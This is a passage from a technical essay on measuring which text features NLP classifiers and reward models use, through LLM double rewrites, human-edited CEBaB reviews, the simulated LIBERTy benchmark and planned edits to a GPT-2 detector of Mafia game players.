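With a single rewrite, an initial vowel looks harmful because the version with the vowel has typos and the version without it does not. After a second rewrite, neither version has typos. The first rewrite also changed "girlfriend" to "ex-girlfriend", and the second kept that change, so that difference cancels out too.

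In symbols, write the score as $g(W) + h(\xi)$, where *W* is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it does not, and ξ stands for everything the rewriter changes by accident. For a text that starts out with the attribute, a single rewrite gives

$$g(1) - g(0) + h(\xi_{\text{original}}) - h(\xi_{\text{rewrite}})$$

The last two terms are the bias, and they do not average out because rewriters tend to improve a text. The double rewrite replaces $h(\xi_{\text{original}})$ with $h(\xi_{\text{second rewrite}})$. If the accidental changes follow the same pattern both times, the two *h* terms are equal on average and only the effect remains.

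### Two assumptions

The argument first requires that the accidental changes do not depend on whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute. For example, GPT-4o must be equally likely to correct a typo in either case.

An example from Reber and colleagues suggests how this can go wrong. GPT-4o lengthened an answer about solid-state drives, and its score from a reward model rose from 0.134 to 0.174. After GPT-4o shortened the answer again, the score was 0.163. The estimated effect of length is therefore 0.040 from the single rewrite and 0.010 from the double rewrite. Part of the difference arises because GPT-4o also cleaned up the punctuation, but the opening of the re-shortened answer is still wordier than the original. If GPT-4o often fails to cut as much as it added, the double rewrite compares long answers with fairly long ones and understates the effect of length.

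The second assumption is that the effects of the attribute and the accidental changes add up in the score, so correcting typos changes the score by the same amount whether or not the text has the attribute. This is often false for a detector that outputs probabilities. Suppose an accusation adds 1 to the log-odds, correcting typos also adds 1, and a player starts at log-odds of 0. The accusation raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 in the original spelling, but from 0.73 to 0.88 in the corrected spelling, so the double rewrite would find an effect of 0.15 instead of 0.23. The effect is 1 in both cases on the log-odds scale, which is a good reason to use that scale.

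Under these two assumptions and some technical conditions, Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer on average and gets closer to it as the sample grows. They present the theorem as showing that imperfect rewrites can work, and leave the question of whether they work in practice to experiments.

### Tests of the double rewrite

In the full vowel experiment, the researchers raised the share of misspelled words step by step. The naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further and further below zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

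They next used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should be about zero. This time they changed only which reviews were in the sample, from an even mix to one in which every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed with the mix. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards as the link between length and sentiment grew stronger.

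A third test used helpfulness, an attribute that a reward model should score highly. The naive estimate of helpfulness rose as the researchers made helpful answers more likely to be complex. The rewriting estimates stayed nearly constant, and the double rewrite was the steadier of the two.

Nobody knows the exact effect in any of these tests. Reber and colleagues reasoned that a vowel should not matter, which is surely right, and that length should not matter to a sentiment classifier, which is likely. The double-rewrite estimates hardly changed with the mix of texts, which is better evidence. The model was the same throughout, so an estimate that changes with the mix must reflect something besides the model's response to the attribute.

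The choice of method also matters for reward models that developers use. For several leading models, the naive method gave much larger effects than the double rewrite for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The developers of one of these models wanted to remove several biases of an earlier model, including a preference for long answers. The double rewrite suggests that they made less progress on length than the naive method indicates, and that they may have accidentally penalised complexity.

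Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. The answer about solid-state drives is a reason for some caution about this conclusion, because an incomplete second rewrite would matter most for length. Measuring the length of the rewrites would show how much it matters. The method is cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

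### Edits written by people

To check whether an explanation method gives correct effects, researchers need known effects to compare them with. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) obtained these for *CEBaB* by paying people to edit restaurant reviews. An editor might get a review that praised the food and decor but complained about the waiter, and be told to make it negative about the food without changing anything else. The editors turned 2,299 original reviews into a collection of 15,089 texts covering food, service, ambiance and noise. Five other people then labelled each text. For 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value.

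The effect of an edit on a model is the model's score for the edited review minus its score for the original. When editors changed a review's description of the food from bad to good, the rating predicted by a version of BERT rose by 1.90 stars on average, and human readers' ratings rose by 1.84. For the same change to service, BERT's rating rose by 1.42 stars and the readers' by 0.98. BERT apparently relied on service more than the readers did. The lens model compares utilization with validity in the same way, but uses correlations instead of effects.

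Abraham and colleagues used these known effects to grade methods that estimate a concept's effect without seeing the edited reviews. Most did no better than a simple baseline, which finds a different review with the desired combination of aspects and compares its score with the original's. Several of the methods that performed poorly use the model's internal activity.

A year later, *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to write the edits. ChatGPT's average error on CEBaB was 0.30, where 0 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for the 2022 baseline and 0.52 for the researchers' own improved way of finding similar reviews. Averaging over ten rewrites of each review reduced ChatGPT's error to 0.28.

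Gat and colleagues also point out that "the effect of a concept" can mean two things. Suppose a patient describes a severe cough and a sore throat, which a severe cough can cause, and a model suggests a diagnosis. Deleting only the cough from the description gives its direct effect on the model. If the patient would not have had a sore throat without the cough, deleting both gives the cough's total effect. This distinction hardly matters in CEBaB, because a restaurant's food and its noise level have little influence on each other.

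### Known effects from a simulated world

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of texts about imaginary people. They wrote equations that determine the facts about each person, then had GPT-4o turn those facts into a text of 300 words or more. The benchmark has three sets of texts: interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts workplace violence; patients' descriptions of symptoms; and personal statements by job applicants.

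The nurses' age and length of service are each divided into three groups, numbered 0 to 2. The service group is 0.8 times the age group plus a random amount, rounded and kept between 0 and 2. A nurse in the youngest group with a random amount of 0.1 gets 0.1, which rounds to group 0, or 4–9 years of service. To create the counterfactual, the researchers change the age group to 2 and keep the random amount. The equation now gives 1.7, which rounds to group 2, or 20–25 years. GPT-4o then writes a new interview from the updated facts, using the same outline and invented biographical details as before. The researchers turn off the randomness in its writing.

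Toker and colleagues trained or prompted five models, including GPT-4o, to make the predictions, and tested eight explanation methods on them. The error in the table is the distance between the estimated and the actual change in a model's prediction. The order score is the share of comparisons in which a method correctly identifies which of two changes raises the probability of an outcome more. Guessing would be right about half the time.

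| Method | Error (0 is best) | Order score (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the text with a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Find a real text with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Find a text with similar concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Find a text with a similar general meaning | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Find a text that a pre-trained network represents similarly | 0.51 | 0.64 |
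| The same, after training the network on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Erase the concept from the model's activity (symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Share out credit among concepts (overall rankings only) | – | – |

The best method had an error of 0.34 and an order score of 0.74, which leaves much room for improvement. It had an advantage with one of the five models, a version of DeBERTa, because it finds similar texts using a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. Its error was 0.16 for that model and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

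For one case from each set of texts, the researchers also list the three most important concepts beside each method's top three. Every method missed an important concept in at least one case. The best method found all three for the symptoms but missed the nurse's department in the interviews and race in the job applications.

### Why rewriting did worse in the simulation

Rewriting with a language model had been the best approach on CEBaB, but here its order score was no better than guessing. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how each benchmark defines the right answer. CEBaB's answers come from people who made small edits to short reviews, and a language model makes similar edits. In the simulation, the answers come from equations that the language model is not given. In one printed example, changing a nurse from male to female also moves her from psychiatry to intensive care,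 because gender influences department in the equations.

The choice of prompt may also have made the rewriting method's results slightly worse. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts and used the one that instructs the language model to hold a concept's causes fixed and let its consequences change. They call it the best of the four, but in their results a prompt to hold everything else fixed did better on both measures, with an error of 0.54 against 0.57 and an order score of 0.58 against 0.54. Both errors are well above the best method's 0.34.

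The poor result is less worrying than it looks if the goal is to find out whether a model uses a feature. That depends on the direct effect, which is how the prediction changes when the feature changes and the rest of the text stays the same. The simulation grades methods on the total effect, which includes changes the feature causes elsewhere in the text, so a rewriter that changed the nurse's gender perfectly but kept the nurse in psychiatry would score lower. CEBaB is closer to what the Mafia check needs, although its reviews are much simpler than a conversation among ten people.

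The simulated texts also show how sensitive each model is to a concept. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which they did not train on the task, were less sensitive to race, gender and age than the other models. They attribute this to the companies' efforts to reduce bias. Most of the published figures show this lower sensitivity, but when the researchers changed a nurse's race, GPT-4o's predictions changed more than those of any other model.

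### An intervention for Mafia

Ibraheem and colleagues published the games, so a team could run the direct test on a retrained copy of their GPT-2 model. The most obvious edit is to delete an accusation, but that also removes a message, and the number of messages can affect the score by itself. It therefore has to stay the same. Where an accusation is part of a longer message, the editor can cut just that part. Where it is the whole message, the editor needs a replacement of similar length. For "I bet it's Mandy", three replacements would be enough:

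| Version | Replacement | Names a player | Accuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded | "my guess is Mandy" | yes | yes |
| Name only | "nice meeting you Mandy" | yes | no |
| Neutral | "nice meeting you all" | no | no |

The effect of accusing is the reworded score minus the name-only score, and the effect of naming someone is the name-only score minus the neutral score. As in the double rewrite, both comparisons use only edited texts. The difference between the original and reworded scores shows how much editing alone changes the score.

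To test adding an accusation, the editor takes a player who accused nobody, picks one of that player's messages at random and writes the same three versions of it. The accused player must still be in the game.

The results should be in log-odds. If removing two accusations lowers the log-odds by 2 for both P0 and P5, P0's score falls from 0.98 to 0.87, while P5's falls from 0.43 to 0.09. In probabilities, the accusations would seem to matter about three times as much for P5.

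GPT-2's training data should not include the games in question. If the data included "I bet it's Mandy" as a mafioso's words, GPT-2 might give the original a high ratio because it had memorised the line, and any replacement would seem to lower the score.

At the rates in the five hand-labelled training games, 18 games would contain about 135 accusations, so a team would have to write about 400 replacements. If accusing changes the log-odds by 0.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, the team needs about 87 independent accusations for an 80% chance of a significant result. With the intracluster correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, 135 accusations are equivalent to about 82 independent ones, so 18 games would be roughly enough.

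The people who write the replacements should not know the players' roles or scores. A second person, who doesn't know which version is which, should check that only the messages meant to be accusing contain accusations.

### Should the other players' replies change?

After Julie accused Mandy, Mandy answered "C'mon guy". If Julie's message becomes "nice meeting you Mandy", the answer no longer makes much sense. One could rewrite the answer too, but then the other players might have voted differently, and soon the whole game would need rewriting.

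In Ibraheem and colleagues' formula, other people's messages matter only as context for the target player's own. If $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the player's message *i*, editing message *k* changes the player's log-odds by

$$\Delta = (\ell_k' - \ell_k) + \sum_{i>k}(\ell_i' - \ell_i)$$

where the sum runs over the player's later messages and the dashes mark values after the edit. The first part depends only on the new message and on what came before it, so no reply can affect it. Replies matter only for the second part.

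Suppose an edit lowers the ratio of the edited message from 2.0 to 1.2, and that of a later message from 1.5 to 1.4. These changes lower the log-odds by 0.51 and 0.07, a total of 0.58, so a player who scored 0.63 would now score 0.49. Nearly all of the change comes from the edited message, so Mandy's answer hardly matters.

The main test should therefore leave the replies as they are, which matches the definition of use. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether awkward replies are a problem. If the second part is large, the team can repeat the analysis with accusations that nobody answered. Letting the replies change would measure the score a player would have received if they had not accused anyone. This total effect depends on how people play Mafia as well as on the model.

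Replies are a bigger problem when the detector reads the whole transcript. If Mandy had written "why are you accusing me?", a large language model could infer that Julie had accused her. The editor would then have to change any reply that reveals the accusation, and make the same change in every version.

Such a detector may also name suspects instead of giving probabilities. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) handles this kind of behaviour by editing a prompt and measuring how often a model does something before and after the edit. It counts a claimed cause as true if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changes by 15 points or less. In one case, how often a language model misstated a function's range depended on whether two parameters were named "max" and "min" or "a" and "b". The same method would work for the detector that Kao and colleagues built.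 That detector gave Elliot's accusations as a reason for suspecting Elliot, so a researcher could replace the accusations, run the detector 50 times on each version and compare how often it names Elliot.

### Edits that produce strange texts

Some edits make no sense for the text being edited. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the result was a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They read samples to find such cases, and used only collections in which the attribute made sense throughout. GPT-4o also sometimes answered a question instead of rewriting it, until they added an instruction not to answer.

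A model's response to a strange text reveals little about how it treats ordinary ones. "Nice meeting you Mandy" is normal at the start of a Mafia game but odd two minutes before a vote. GPT-2 would assign the late greeting a very low probability for either role, and the ratio of two very small probabilities can be erratic. Editors can reduce this problem by taking replacement messages from the same stage of other games.

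Changing one feature without the others that normally go with it can make a text strange. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) criticises tests that change a single concept for this reason, and because they miss combinations of features that matter only together. It instead uses real texts that differ in several ways. Those texts are coherent, but if a score changes between two of them, it is harder to tell which difference caused it.

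In Mafia, some features cannot change alone even in principle. Feature 3, for example, never occurs without Feature 1. The name-only version can separate naming from accusing, but no edit can add an accusation that doesn't refer to somebody. The result also depends on the editor's instructions, just as a count depends on the codebook, because "It's Mandy" and "Mandy seems a bit quiet" are both accusations but might have quite different effects.

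### When two cues do the same job

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.90 to any player who accuses another player or asks who to eliminate, and 0.30 to everyone else. Dev does both. Removing only his accusations or only his question leaves his score at 0.90, because either behaviour is enough to produce it. A researcher who tried one edit at a time would wrongly conclude that the model uses neither.

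*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that tests of this kind systematically miss such causes, and that these causes are common in neural networks. One sign is that developers can often remove parts of a trained network with little loss of performance. The paper also describes networks in which one cause, while active, stops another from having an effect. For instance, a model might ignore questions from players who have accused someone, so the questions would affect its prediction only after an editor removed the accusations.

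Adding a feature is a partial remedy. If Ana makes no accusations and asks no questions, adding either one accusation or one question raises Ana's score from 0.30 to 0.90. If adding a feature has an effect but removing it has none, this suggests that something else in the original texts had the same effect.

The other remedy is to remove features together. Removing both of Dev's cues lowers the score to 0.30. The Mafia study has four features, so there are only six pairs to test. But the researchers can only remove features they know about. If nobody has identified the second cue, every version of Dev's text will still contain it.
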